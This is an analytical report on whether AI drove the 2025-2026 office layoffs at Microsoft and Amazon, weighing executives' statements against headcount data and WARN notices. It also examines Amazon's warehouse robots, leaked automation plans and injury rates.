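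The layoffs of 6 July 2026 fell mainly on Xbox and on the commercial business, which sells to companies and public bodies. Xbox lost 1,600 of the 4,800 jobs cut, and Microsoft said it would cut more there during the year. Asha Sharma, who had taken over the division earlier in 2026, told staff that its profit margins were between a third and a tenth of those at comparable businesses. Fortune's *‘Our business today is not healthy’* (2026) reports that Sharma also blamed the rising cost of console components. According to Microsoft's accounts, gaming revenue had fallen 7% in the first three months of the year, while the company's total revenue rose 18%.

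In *The latest in our company transformation*, Coleman told employees that "the roles eliminated today are not being replaced by AI". She added that AI could now automate some of the staff's daily tasks. Both statements can be true if those tasks belonged mostly to people who stayed, or made up only a small part of the eliminated jobs. Microsoft president Brad Smith has similarly argued that AI will reshape work rather than eliminate it, according to GeekWire.

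If Coleman's denial is accurate, it rules out substitution and perhaps anticipatory cuts, but AI could still have contributed in other ways. She wrote that Microsoft was directing its people and investment towards its priorities, which is compatible with spending less on salaries and more on AI. In the commercial business, Microsoft was also placing more engineers alongside customers to help them adopt new technology. If customers' interest in AI led Microsoft to replace some sales and consulting staff with engineers, AI helped cause the layoffs even though no AI system took over those jobs. Coleman gave too little detail about the commercial cuts to show how many were made for this reason.

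In October 2026, Microsoft made a much larger exit offer, to about 60,000 employees in the United States, Canada, India and the United Kingdom. According to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*, US staff who accepted would receive at least eight weeks' pay, continued stock vesting and health care. Employees had until the first week of December to decide, and those who accepted would leave on 31 December.

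Microsoft told John that it expected fewer than 5%, or under 3,000 people, to accept. If 30% accepted, as with the retirement offer, 18,000 would leave. A rate that high seems much less likely, because the earlier programme had better terms and went to long-serving employees, many of whom may already have been thinking about retirement. A spokesperson said that Microsoft wanted "the right talent in the right places" and did not intend to cut its workforce significantly.

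Eligible teams include finance, human resources, Xbox, Windows and the people who build Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The company excluded security, marketing and commercial teams, and some data-centre staff. This selection does not suggest a simple plan to replace people with AI, which would probably have included marketing, since generative AI can produce advertising copy and images. Protecting the teams that run data centres and serve business customers fits Microsoft's stated priorities better, though it does not explain why Copilot staff received the offer. If Microsoft leaves the posts empty, it will have cut them through attrition rather than layoffs.

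### What happened to total headcount

Nadella wrote in July 2025 that headcount was "relatively unchanged", and Microsoft did report about 228,000 employees at the end of both June 2024 and June 2025. But the second count was probably taken before most of the 2025 layoffs took effect. Microsoft announced the July round two days after that count, and US employees given 60 days' notice on 13 May could have stayed on the payroll until 12 July.

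At the end of June 2026, Microsoft employed about 223,000 people, 5,000 fewer than a year earlier. If all 15,300 people laid off in 2025 left between those two dates, Microsoft must have hired about 10,000 more people than it lost through resignations, retirements and other departures. If the May and June layoffs had already taken effect and only the July group left in that period, that excess is about 4,000.

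Microsoft may have needed slightly fewer new hires than that, because some people whose jobs it cut may have moved to other posts. Coleman wrote that the company had redeployed more than 4,000 employees in the year to July 2026. Even so, other people made up for a large part of the cuts. Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, told John, "They have been hiring while they have been laying people off." AI is therefore unlikely to have simply replaced all 15,300 people.

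The totals don't show whether AI replaced workers in particular jobs. If AI took over the work of 500 programmers and Microsoft hired 500 data-centre technicians in the same year, total headcount would not change. The figures by function are only slightly more informative. Microsoft had 89,000 people in operations in both June 2025 and June 2026, so the net fall of 5,000 came from the rest of the company, meaning product development, sales and marketing, and administration. Operations covers customer support, data centres, consulting and manufacturing, so growth in one of these could have hidden AI-related cuts in another.

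Headcount also does not show how many people Microsoft would have employed without AI. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue was 18% higher than a year earlier, although it had fewer employees. AI may have allowed it to avoid hiring, but much of the growth came from cloud computing, where a company can increase revenue by adding servers without a similar increase in staff.

### The dispute over foreign workers

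Some critics thought Microsoft was replacing American employees with foreign workers. In July 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised technology companies that laid off 9,000 people and then applied for visas for overseas workers, an apparent reference to Microsoft. The dispute concerned the H-1B visa, which lets US employers hire foreigners for specialised jobs.

Microsoft replied that its visa applications were unrelated to the layoffs and that employees on H-1B visas had lost their jobs too. It said 78% of its petitions over the previous 12 months were to extend the visas of existing employees, so counting all its petitions would greatly overstate its hiring from abroad. The other 22% could include new hires, and Microsoft's reply does not show whether any of them took over the work of laid-off employees.

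Microsoft's US workforce fell from 125,000 to 121,000 in the year to June 2026, while its workforce elsewhere fell from 103,000 to 102,000. These figures provide little support for the idea that it moved many jobs abroad. They can't settle the visa dispute, because the US total includes H-1B employees. A better test would compare the job titles and locations in new visa applications with those in the layoff notices. A close match would suggest that Microsoft still needed people to do the work, which would be evidence against AI having replaced them.

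## Why did Amazon cut 30,000 office jobs?

Amazon cut about 30,000 office jobs in two rounds, in October 2025 and January 2026. Chief executive Andy Jassy had forecast in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's office staff, but he said the October cuts were about culture and were not driven by AI, "not right now, at least". Layoff notices partly support his account, because Amazon cut many people with managerial titles, but software engineers were the largest group in both rounds.

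### The size of the cuts

Amazon followed the two large rounds with several small ones. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Cut 14,000 Jobs as Jassy Looks to Ease Bureaucracy* (2025) and Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026) name many of the units affected.

| Date | Posts cut | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | About 14,000 | Logistics, payments, video games, cloud computing, human resources and others |
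| 28 January 2026 | About 16,000 | Retail, devices, artificial general intelligence and others |
| July 2026 | Not disclosed | Artificial general intelligence |
| 7 October 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Mainly retail, including customer service |
| Late October 2026 | About 250 | Devices and services |
| 1 December 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business, human resources |

The 30,000 jobs are 8.6% of a corporate workforce of about 350,000. According to GeekWire, that workforce figure dates from early 2023, and Amazon had not updated it by June 2025. The share would be 10% if Amazon had 300,000 office staff in October 2025, and 7.5% if it had 400,000. These figures exclude the warehouse workers who make up most of Amazon's 1.56 million employees.

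Amazon had already cut about 27,000 corporate jobs between late 2022 and early 2023, which brings the total since Jassy took over in mid-2021 to at least 57,000, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs*. Generative AI can hardly explain those earlier cuts, so the size of the later ones is not in itself evidence that AI caused them.

The number of people who lost their jobs is probably below 30,000, because Amazon gave most of those affected 90 days to look for another job inside the company. According to GeekWire, Amazon told Washington state in its January notice that anyone who secured a transfer in time would not be laid off. In October, Amazon described 14,000 as the "overall reduction" after cutting in some areas and hiring in others, which sounds like a net figure. If so, it eliminated more than 14,000 jobs in that round. In January, Amazon said the changes would affect about 16,000 roles,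 without subtracting any hiring.

### What Amazon's executives said

Jassy made his forecast in a memo to employees on 17 June 2025. He wrote that Amazon would need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in other kinds of jobs, and that it was "hard to know exactly where this nets out". But he expected that efficiency gains from AI "will reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years. Amazon had built or was building more than 1,000 AI services and applications, which he called a small fraction of what was to come.

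Jassy did not specify in the memo how many jobs would be lost or which ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) later reported that Amazon had said it planned to use generative AI to replace corporate workers. That goes further than the memo, in which Jassy predicted a smaller workforce but did not announce a programme of job cuts.

The press reported the layoffs before Amazon announced them. On 14 October, *Amazon is planning a new wave of layoffs, sources say* (Del Rey, 2025) reported that the company was preparing to cut up to 15% of its human resources staff, with further layoffs likely elsewhere. On 27 October, Reuters reported that the total could reach 30,000.

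Beth Galetti, the senior vice president for human resources, announced the 14,000 cuts the next day in a message Amazon published. She presented them as continuing work Jassy began in 2024 to remove management layers and bureaucracy. Axios' *Amazon will cut 14,000 corporate roles, nods to AI-driven changes* (2025) counted four mentions of removing "layers".

Galetti expected staff to ask why a company that was performing well would cut jobs, and she brought up AI in her answer. She called the current generation of AI "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" and wrote that it was helping companies innovate much faster, so Amazon had to be organised "more leanly". In this argument, AI makes it more important for a company to move quickly, and a company with fewer layers can do so. Galetti did not write that AI would do the work of the people leaving. According to The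 Daily Beast, an Amazon spokesperson said that AI was not the reason for the vast majority of the reductions.

Jassy went further on an earnings call on 30 October, saying the announcement was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", as Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) reports. "It's culture," he said. He said Amazon had grown so fast for several years that it had ended up with many more people and layers. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, he argued that extra layers can weaken the "ownership" of the people who do the actual work, who should be making most of the "two-way-door decisions". Amazon uses that term for choices that a company can easily reverse and should therefore make quickly.

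Galetti announced another 16,000 cuts on 28 January 2026. She wrote on Amazon's website that many teams had finished reorganising in October, but others "did not complete that work until now". She again wrote of reducing layers and bureaucracy. This time she did not mention AI, and the closest she came was "a world that's changing faster than ever". CTV News reports that Amazon described the January round as streamlining and denied that it was replacing people with AI.

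### Whether the statements conflict

Jassy's forecast and his denial are compatible. The forecast covered several years, so it could still come true even if AI didn't cause the first cuts after it. He also said "not right now," which didn't rule out AI causing later cuts.

Jassy's denial is harder to reconcile with Galetti's October message. The two are consistent if "AI-driven" means that an AI system now does the work, because neither Jassy nor Galetti claimed that. But the denial was too strong if the term means that Amazon would have cut fewer jobs without the AI boom. Galetti had suggested this two days earlier, when she gave AI as a reason for the company to become leaner, and Jassy made a similar argument on the call itself, when he linked the need to be lean and flat to the technological change under way.

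AI probably did not start the reorganisation. Amazon was already removing layers of management in 2024, before Jassy's forecast, and most of Galetti's October message would make sense without the paragraph about AI. AI may still have made the cuts larger or more urgent. The spokesperson's phrase "the vast majority" also implies that AI was the reason for some of them, and even 5% of the October round would be 700 jobs.

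The statements also don't rule out cuts made in anticipation of AI. By October, Amazon's managers had known for four months that their chief executive expected AI to shrink the office workforce. A manager choosing which posts to cut could reasonably have picked those that AI seemed likely to take over, even if the official purpose was to remove layers. A reorganisation about culture could then also have reflected expectations about AI, though there is no direct evidence that managers chose posts this way.

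Galetti hinted in her October message that the next round might have more to do with AI. She referred to what Jassy had said earlier in the year, when he used "efficiency gains" to mean savings from AI, and wrote that Amazon expected to find more places to "realize efficiency gains" in 2026. Yet in January she described the new cuts as unfinished work from October. The Reuters report from before the first announcement supports her, because the two rounds add up to the 30,000 it mentioned. Amazon had probably planned most of the January cuts by October. If so, her not mentioning AI in January does not mean that the reasons had changed.

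Jassy's claim that the cuts were "not really financially driven" is plausible if he meant that Amazon was not short of money. CRN reported that in the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's revenue rose 12% to $180 billion and its operating income was $17.4 billion. But a profitable company can still cut jobs to pay for something else. KUOW's *Amazon cuts over 2,300 jobs in Washington* points out that a smaller workforce frees money for data centres, and Galetti wrote that the October cuts would shift resources towards Amazon's "biggest bets". Assuming each job cost $200,000 a year, cutting 30,000 would save $6 billion a year, which is substantial even for Amazon but does not show that saving money was the aim.

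### Which jobs Amazon cut

Amazon has its headquarters in Washington state and filed WARN notices there for 2,303 employees in October and 2,198 in January, which together make up 15% of the 30,000 cuts. The Seattle area has more than 50,000 of Amazon's corporate workers, or at least 14% of the usual company-wide figure of 350,000, so Washington's share of the cuts roughly matched its share of the corporate workforce.

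Software development engineers made up more than 600 of the October cuts, or about 26%, according to GeekWire. More than 500 of the jobs cut, about 22%, had manager-level titles. The rest included recruiters and other human resources staff, and people in marketing, advertising and legal work. The Washington figures do not support Quiroz-Gutierrez's claim that the October cuts mostly affected middle managers.

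These proportions partly support Amazon's account. If every manager has seven direct reports, about one employee in seven, or 14%, is a manager. At a company with that ratio, a round in which 22% of the cuts were managers would have cut managers at a higher rate than other employees. But Amazon's actual ratio may be different, and some people with managerial titles may manage no one, as at Microsoft.

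The January notice fits delayering better. GeekWire found a significant number of "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" jobs in the software and product teams, which suggests Amazon was removing levels of supervision there. But software developers were again the largest group, and more than half of the cuts were in core product and engineering teams. The notice included few legal, tax and advertising sales jobs, which Amazon had cut in October.

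Dismissing an engineer who manages nobody does not remove a layer of management, but it might still be part of a reorganisation. For example, Amazon might have merged two teams, kept one manager and cut engineers whose work overlapped. The notices list job titles but not who reported to whom, so outsiders can't tell how often that happened.

The news aggregator Particle.news reported in *State Filings Show Engineers Took the Biggest Hit in Amazon's October Layoffs* that engineers made up nearly 40% of more than 4,700 cuts in Washington, California, New York and New Jersey. GeekWire's figure for Washington alone was 26%. The difference may be partly because Particle.news counted all engineering jobs, while GeekWire counted only software development engineers. Among engineers, mid-level software engineers were the most affected.

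The number of engineers laid off prompted suspicion that AI coding tools had replaced them. GeekWire noted that Amazon had introduced its own coding tool, Kiro, in July 2025, three months before the cuts. That is a short time for a new tool to make hundreds of engineers unnecessary, although Amazon's staff may have used other tools earlier. As at Microsoft, engineers may also have made up a large share of the Washington staff before the cuts.

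Some of the engineers and designers who lost their jobs in October probably lost them because Amazon had stopped making the games they worked on. According to Particle.news, an internal memo from Steve Boom, the executive in charge of games, described significant cuts at studios in Irvine and San Diego and a halt to much of Amazon's work on big-budget online games.

The recruiters' job losses are harder to classify. A company that is hiring less needs fewer recruiters, whether or not software can screen applicants. If AI is one reason for the lower hiring, it contributed to these losses indirectly. The reported plan to cut up to 15% of human resources staff is also hard to explain by the removal of layers alone, since the October round removed only about 4% of office jobs overall. Removing layers across the company might affect some departments more than others, but a gap that large suggests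 that Amazon also wanted less human resources work or expected to do it with fewer people.

Amazon was encouraging its staff to use AI, and two senior employees described the pressure in OPB's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (2026). Screenshots showed a dashboard that managers allegedly used to track how often people used AI tools. Both employees expected their usage to count in their performance reviews, but an Amazon spokesperson denied that it did. If the employees are right, managers cared about AI adoption, but frequent use of AI tools does not show that they saved enough work to eliminate a job.

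### Senator Gallego's questions

On 1 December 2025, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Jassy asking for the details missing from Amazon's public statements (Office of Senator Gallego, 2025). He noted that Amazon was cutting jobs while its revenue and share price were rising. He also quoted Jassy's June forecast and complained that Jassy had told workers to learn about AI without firmly committing the company to retraining those who might lose their jobs.

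Gallego sent five sets of questions and wanted written answers by 15 December. He first asked what had led to the cuts and requested a breakdown by business unit, job category and state. He then asked how far automation, AI or offshoring had influenced the cuts and which functions Amazon had "replaced or consolidated". The remaining questions covered internal transfers, plans to prevent further displacement, and retraining.

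The second question matters most for establishing the cause. Because Gallego asked whether AI had *influenced* the cuts, Amazon could not fully answer by repeating that AI systems had not taken over the jobs. It would also have to address any cuts made in anticipation of AI. A list of the functions Amazon had replaced, separate from those it had merged, would help distinguish replacing workers with AI from removing layers of management. Some jobs could also have been lost to offshoring rather than to AI or surplus management, a possibility that neither Jassy nor Galetti addressed when explaining the cuts.

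Amazon was not obliged to answer Senator Gallego's letter, because a letter from one senator isn't binding. Galetti's January message to staff, sent six weeks after Gallego's deadline, did not break down the job cuts by business unit, job category or cause.

### The smaller rounds of 2026

In her January message, Galetti wrote that broad reductions every few months were "not our plan", but that teams would keep making adjustments. The later rounds were consistent with this. The three from October to December 2026 cut fewer than 2,250 jobs in total, or less than 0.7% of 350,000 office jobs.

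Amazon also cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence unit in the January round and confirmed more cuts there in July, as KIRO 7's *Amazon announces layoffs in artificial general intelligence group* (2026) reports. These cuts do not rule out the possibility that Amazon cut other staff to pay for AI, because the money could have gone to data centres and chips instead of researchers' salaries.

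In August, Amazon laid off 121 people in Washington state, in corporate and warehouse jobs. The largest group was 49 people at one building in Bellevue. They ranged from entry-level software engineers and applied scientists to a vice president in the legal department (Schlosser, 2026, *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs*). It would be hard to attribute layoffs across such varied jobs to a single AI tool.

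The October round fell mainly on the Stores unit, which runs the retail website. It cut fewer than 1,000 office workers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026), a Reuters report. KIRO 7's *Amazon layoffs hit hundreds in retail; Seattle impact unclear* (2026) reports cuts in customer service, support for businesses that sell through Amazon, and engineering, in the United States, India and the United Kingdom. Amazon said only that it had "adjusted parts of our Stores business" to help it deliver on its priorities.

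AI seems more likely to have replaced workers in this round than in any other, because AI agents already handle much of the customer service work at Salesforce. But Amazon did not say how many of the jobs cut were in customer service or what happened to the work. An AI system, other staff or an outside contractor could have taken it over, and the company's statement is consistent with all three.

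A notice filed in November listed another 95 job cuts in Washington. Amazon told Bishop (*Filing*, 2026) that these were part of the retail cuts it had already announced, so adding them to the October total would count them twice.

On 1 December 2026, Amazon cut fewer than 1,000 more jobs, in human resources and in the units that handle books, Kindle and Amazon Business (its service for business customers). Spokesperson Brad Glasser called it "a relatively small number of roles" and said the new structure would help the company deliver on its priorities. Amazon had given almost the same explanation in October.

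It is less clear whether Amazon denied that AI caused the December cuts. *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026), an article on the entertainment site Baller Alert, says that it did and that the company blamed bureaucracy from its pandemic hiring. But the article quotes no such denial, and its quoted statement from Glasser mentions neither AI nor bureaucracy. EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports more cautiously that Amazon "has not said artificial intelligence directly caused" the cuts. Jassy's October 2025 remark is therefore the company's clearest denial, but he was speaking only about the first 14,000 jobs.

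## What is Amazon automating in its warehouses?

Amazon is automating the storage, picking, packing, sorting and transport of goods within its warehouses. People still do much of the handling and step in when the machines fail. In 2025, the company's automation team expected robots to let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Because the reduction would come mostly from not hiring, it would cause few layoffs, unlike the cuts to Amazon's office staff.

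### From delivery truck to loading dock

The amount of automation varies by warehouse. The warehouse in Kent, Washington, opened in 2016 and has about 3,500 workers. The one in Shreveport, Louisiana, opened in 2024 and was Amazon's first to combine eight robot systems, according to Fortune (2024).

At Kent, some workers unload goods from trucks onto a conveyor belt and others stow them by hand in shelving units called pods, Supply Chain Dive reported after a visit in August 2026. Amazon is trying to automate stowing elsewhere. Its robot Vulcan has a sense of touch and can stow and pick. Del Rey (2025) reported in *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* that Vulcan was active in only a couple of facilities and handled only the top and bottom shelves of each four-shelf unit, while people handled the middle two. A large robotic system in Garner, North Carolina, also specialises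 in stowing. QOSHE's *What will the robot jobs apocalypse look like?* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article, describes robots there as already crowding out human workers.

The pods at Kent stand in a fenced area. When a worker needs an item, a wheeled robot called Hercules carries the whole pod to the workstation, so nobody has to walk to the shelf. Staff clear objects from the floor and restart robots that have stopped. Amazon has used robots since it bought the manufacturer Kiva Systems in 2012. Shreveport has a newer storage system, Sequoia, which spans several levels and can hold 30 million products.

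Picking means taking a customer's item out of storage. At Kent, a projector lights up the right part of the pod and a person moves the item into a container. At Shreveport, an AI-controlled arm called Sparrow can handle 200 million different products, though that figure does not show what share of the site's picking it does. Some objects remain difficult for robots, particularly tennis balls. In *No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout*, Church describes Amazon engineers watching videos of robots that squeezed yoghurt pouches too hard or knocked ten shampoo bottles off a shelf while picking one.

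How Amazon packs an order depends on the number of items in it. One type of machine at Kent measures each item and applies the right amount of wrapping. Workers pack orders that contain several items, but software recommends the box size and a machine dispenses the tape.

Amazon has automated more of the sorting. At its warehouse in Mt. Juliet, Tennessee, a robotic arm called Robin places parcels on small wheeled robots called Pegasus, which drive them towards the exit docks. At a site in Delaware, robotic arms can lift packages of up to 50 pounds. WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots* reports that workers there now concentrate on inspecting quality and keeping the robots running.

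Proteus may be the last robot to move a parcel. Amazon says it carries wheeled carts weighing up to 800 pounds through the outbound area. People load the trucks at Mt. Juliet and Kent. The parcels then go to sorting centres or to delivery stations, where workers often sort them by hand, put them in bags and set them out for drivers.

### Projects Amazon expanded or dropped in 2026

Amazon dropped Blue Jay, one of its newest robots, within months of announcing it. Blue Jay was a group of robotic arms that could pick, stow and consolidate items at one workstation instead of three. In *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*, published on Amazon's website in October 2025, Greenawalt (2025) wrote that a test site in South Carolina was using it to handle about 75% of the types of item Amazon stores. Amazon shelved the project in January 2026 and reassigned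 its team, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026). In February, Amazon added a note to Greenawalt's article saying that it no longer used Blue Jay but would keep using the underlying technology. A robot that can handle most products may still be too expensive, slow or unreliable to use widely, though Amazon did not explain in its note which problem Blue Jay had.

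Amazon has expanded other projects. Dawn's *Amazon unveils robotic AI warehouse in UK* reports that the Proteus robot was working at 25 US sites, but only in dock areas. In June 2026, Amazon presented a version that can work across the warehouse floor and follow instructions in ordinary language. It is due in Europe in the first half of 2027. Amazon also plans to install STARK, a robot that handles the plastic containers used for goods, at 15 European sites by 2027 after a pilot in Barcelona.

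Amazon may automate its delivery stations later. In August 2026, GeekWire summarised a Business Insider report about Project Tetromino, an internal plan for "fully automated" delivery stations. The planning document called for a pilot site in 2028, five more sites in 2029 and ten in 2030. Amazon said the details were inaccurate and did not reflect its current plans. Even on the document's schedule, the pilot would come too late to contribute to the savings Amazon's automation team expected by 2027.

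### The documents leaked in October 2025

The New York Times obtained internal documents on Amazon's automation plans and published its account in October 2025. Gizmodo's *Leaked Amazon Plans Say Robots Will Help It Avoid Hiring 600,000 Workers* summarises the main figures:

| Subject | Plan or estimate |
|---|---|
| Long-term goal | Automate 75% of operations |
| By 2027 | Avoid more than 160,000 US hires |
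| By 2033 | Avoid more than 600,000 US hires while sales double |
| Saving by 2027 | About 30 cents for each item |
| Shreveport | About 25% fewer workers than without automation |
| Spread of the Shreveport design | About 40 facilities by the end of 2027 |

Amazon could meet the 75% goal without employing 75% fewer people, because machines might do three-quarters of the steps in a process while people do the slowest quarter. Chain Store Age's *Amazon opens next-gen fulfillment center featuring robotics, AI* reports that Shreveport had automated equipment in all its main production areas. Yet the leaked estimate put the site's staffing reduction at only a quarter.

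*Amazon Aims to Replace 600,000 Future Hires With Robots* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Amazon expected to save $12.6 billion in labour costs between 2025 and 2027. That is consistent with the hiring estimate. If the number of avoided jobs rose steadily from zero at the start of 2025 to 160,000 at the end of 2027, Amazon would avoid paying for 240,000 years of full-time work. WHYY gives average pay in these jobs as $22 an hour, or $29 with benefits, so Amazon would save $11.0 billion in wages, or $14.5 billion with benefits included. Wages and benefits alone can account for the $12.6 billion, which suggests that the figure does not subtract the cost of the robots.

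According to the documents, Amazon had also considered replacing the words "automation" and "AI" with "advanced technology" or "cobot", short for collaborative robot, and taking part in parades and toy drives to improve its image. Amazon told the Times that it was not asking employees to avoid particular terms and that its community work had nothing to do with its automation plans. Greenawalt's article about Blue Jay, part of Amazon's own publicity, used both "AI" and "automation" freely the same week the documents leaked.

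Kelly Nantel, an Amazon spokesperson, told Gizmodo that the documents appeared to "reflect the perspective of just one team" and did not represent the company's overall hiring strategy. Udit Madan, who runs Amazon's worldwide operations, told the Times that the company had a record of reinvesting savings from automation in new jobs, such as those at new rural delivery hubs.

Nantel's reply is reasonable for the 160,000, which came from the automation team. A team that builds robots has an incentive to promise large savings, and its projects can fail, as Blue Jay did. The reply is less convincing for the 600,000, because in 2024 Amazon executives had presented the board with the idea of keeping US headcount flat. Business Insider obtained a separate memo that called new robots "critical to flattening Amazon's hiring curve over the next ten years", according to Robotics and Automation News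 (2025). Neither source proves that Amazon adopted the plan, but the ambition appeared in more than one set of documents.

### How sales can double without more staff

The number of employees a company needs is its total output divided by the output per employee, so if both double, the number stays the same. The calculation below starts with Amazon's roughly 1.2 million US employees and treats the leaked figure as exactly 600,000 avoided hires.

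| | 2025 | 2033 without the extra robots | 2033 with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (2025 = 100) | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Output per employee (2025 = 100) | 100 | 133 | 200 |
| US employees | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 1.2 million |
| Change since 2025 | n/a | +600,000 | 0 |

The middle column is an inference from the leaked figures. If output per employee did not change, doubling output would take 2.4 million people, and the robots would make 1.2 million hires unnecessary. The executives' figure was about half that, so they probably assumed that productivity would also rise for other reasons, or that some jobs, such as those in head office, would not grow in line with sales. Higher prices could also increase sales without adding parcels.

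Output per employee would have to grow about 9% a year to double in eight years. That is fast, and if it grew more slowly for a few years, Amazon would have to hire more people than planned.

This calculation doesn't require any layoffs, and Amazon could continue to recruit on a large scale. Suppose that a third of its US staff, or 400,000 people, leave each year. This rate is invented, but warehouse workers do leave quickly. Amazon would have to hire 400,000 people a year just to keep its workforce at 1.2 million. Without the extra robots, it would need roughly another 75,000 a year to reach 1.8 million by 2033. The robots would therefore reduce annual hiring by about 16%. Outsiders could easily miss this reduction because Amazon would still be hiring hundreds of thousands of people a year.

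If sales grew by only 50% while output per employee doubled, Amazon would need 900,000 people, 300,000 fewer than in 2025. Over eight years, that is a reduction of 37,500 a year. Amazon could achieve this without layoffs by leaving fewer than one in ten vacancies unfilled. It would then have no dismissals to report in a WARN notice, and Challenger would count the reduction only if the company announced it.

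Amazon is converting its warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia, to the Shreveport design. An internal analysis estimated that the site would then need up to 1,200 fewer workers, and Amazon planned to make the reduction mainly through attrition, according to Notebookcheck. People hold many of these jobs now, so the robots would take over work that people currently do even if Amazon dismissed no one.

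### What the Shreveport figures imply

Amazon expected to employ 2,500 people at Shreveport once the site was fully running. If that number already reflects the 25% reduction, the warehouse would have needed about 3,330 people without the automation, or about 830 more. Amazon expected to halve the site's staffing needs in 2026 as it added machines, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon reportedly plans to replace 500,000 jobs with robots to cut costs*. If that cut is also measured from 3,330, the site would need about 1,670 fewer people than it would without automation.

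Forty sites with the same savings as Shreveport would need 33,000 to 67,000 fewer workers. That estimate is probably too high, because Shreveport is one of Amazon's largest warehouses. The first site to copy its design, in Virginia Beach, was supposed to bring only about 1,000 full-time jobs. Even the upper figure is less than half of Amazon's 160,000 target for 2027, so the company would also need large savings at other warehouses or delivery stations.

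The automation also creates some jobs. FreightWaves' *Amazon robots are on course to outnumber its human workers* reports that Shreveport needs 30% more people in reliability, maintenance and engineering, and that Amazon has trained more than 700,000 employees since 2019. The 30% increase applies to a small group. If one in ten of the 3,330 workers would have been in those jobs anyway, it would add about 100 jobs, compared with at least 830 fewer jobs elsewhere in the building.

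The number of robots at the site is also unclear. The leaked documents put it at about 1,000, whereas Amazon has referred to "many thousands" of robotic systems there. The documents may count only certain types of machine, so dividing the jobs saved by the number of robots would not reliably show how many workers a robot replaces.

Del Rey asked Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, whether a warehouse with 1,000 workers would employ fewer as Vulcan and other robots improved. "Not less," Brady replied. He expected robots to increase the number of orders, which would create more exceptions for people to handle and more machines for them to maintain. If automation reduces the labor needed per item by 25%, the warehouse must process a third more items to keep all 1,000 workers, and if the reduction is 50%, it must process twice as many. Some sites may grow that much, but the analysis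 for Stone Mountain assumed that employment there would fall. When Church later raised the question, Brady would not guarantee that all jobs would remain.

### Amazon's actual workforce and hiring

Amazon had almost 1.2 million US employees in October 2025, including office staff, according to *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025). Even if all of its roughly 350,000 office workers were in the United States, at least 850,000 people would work in warehouses, delivery, shops and other operations. The 160,000 avoided hires equal between 13% and 19% of Amazon's non-office US workers, depending on how many office workers are abroad.

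EMARKETER reports that Amazon's US workforce had more than tripled since 2018. Amazon therefore added at least 800,000 people in about seven years, or roughly 115,000 a year. At that pace, 160,000 avoided hires would equal nearly a year and a half of growth. But the average includes the pandemic boom, and Amazon has focused on reducing costs since late 2022, so it might not have made some of the hires its automation team planned to avoid even without automation.

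Del Rey had earlier reported that some Amazon teams feared running out of people to hire, partly because warehouse workers left or lost their jobs so quickly. Amazon might therefore have been unable to fill some jobs, and if a robot did that work instead, it would be wrong to count those jobs as lost to automation.

Nantel pointed out that Amazon planned to hire 250,000 people for the 2025 holiday season. This does not contradict the leaked plan, because seasonal jobs are mostly temporary and a company with high turnover can recruit many people without growing. Amazon had also hired 250,000 in each of the two previous years. Seasonal hiring could have stayed flat while the business grew because robots were taking on part of the extra work, although Amazon might also have had more permanent staff available.

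The number of robots has grown much faster. Amazon said it had deployed more than 750,000 when it opened Shreveport in 2024, and the total reached one million in 2025. In November 2026, *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) put it at well over a million and perhaps as many as 1.5 million, about the same as the number of employees, though the upper figure is a loose estimate. Robots do not replace workers one for one, since many of them carry goods to people and several may serve a single workstation.

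The number of employees per building is not conclusive either. Del Rey reports that a Wall Street Journal analysis found Amazon had fewer workers per facility than at any time in the previous 16 years. Part of the decline came from opening many small delivery stations, which need fewer people than large warehouses. Hours worked per item at sites of the same type would be a better measure.

In Europe, Amazon is expanding both its workforce and its use of robots. In June 2026, it planned to invest €10 billion and add 25,000 people there, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon’s ‘Proteus’ Robot Heads to Europe in $11B Automation Push* (2026). Without the robots, it might have planned to hire more people.

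### Robots, injuries and the pace of work

Amazon presents its robots as a way to make warehouse work safer. It reported 8.5% fewer injuries at its robotic sites than at its other sites in 2023, according to a 2024 Fortune article. This is weak evidence that the robots prevent injuries, because robotic warehouses may also be newer or handle lighter goods.

The news organisation Reveal found the opposite pattern in an independent investigation of records from 28 Amazon warehouses in 16 states. The serious-injury rate was more than twice the industry average, Fortune (2019) reported. At the warehouse in Tracy, California, the rate nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. Amazon replied that comparisons with rivals were misleading because it recorded injuries more aggressively than they did. That could explain part of the gap with the industry, but it would explain the increase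 at Tracy only if recording there had also become stricter. The increase does not prove that robots caused more injuries, since the workforce, goods and targets at Tracy may also have changed.

Robots could plausibly increase injuries, because workers walk less but repeat the same movements more often when machines bring the shelves to them. Del Rey reports that robots eliminated miles of daily walking for some staff, but that Amazon at times also raised its targets for picking and stowing. Melonee Wise, whose company Fetch Robotics sold competing machines, criticised Amazon's system for making people reach for awkward places. Vulcan could help because it handles the top and bottom shelves, but whether injuries fall would still depend on how fast Amazon expects people to work on the shelves in between.

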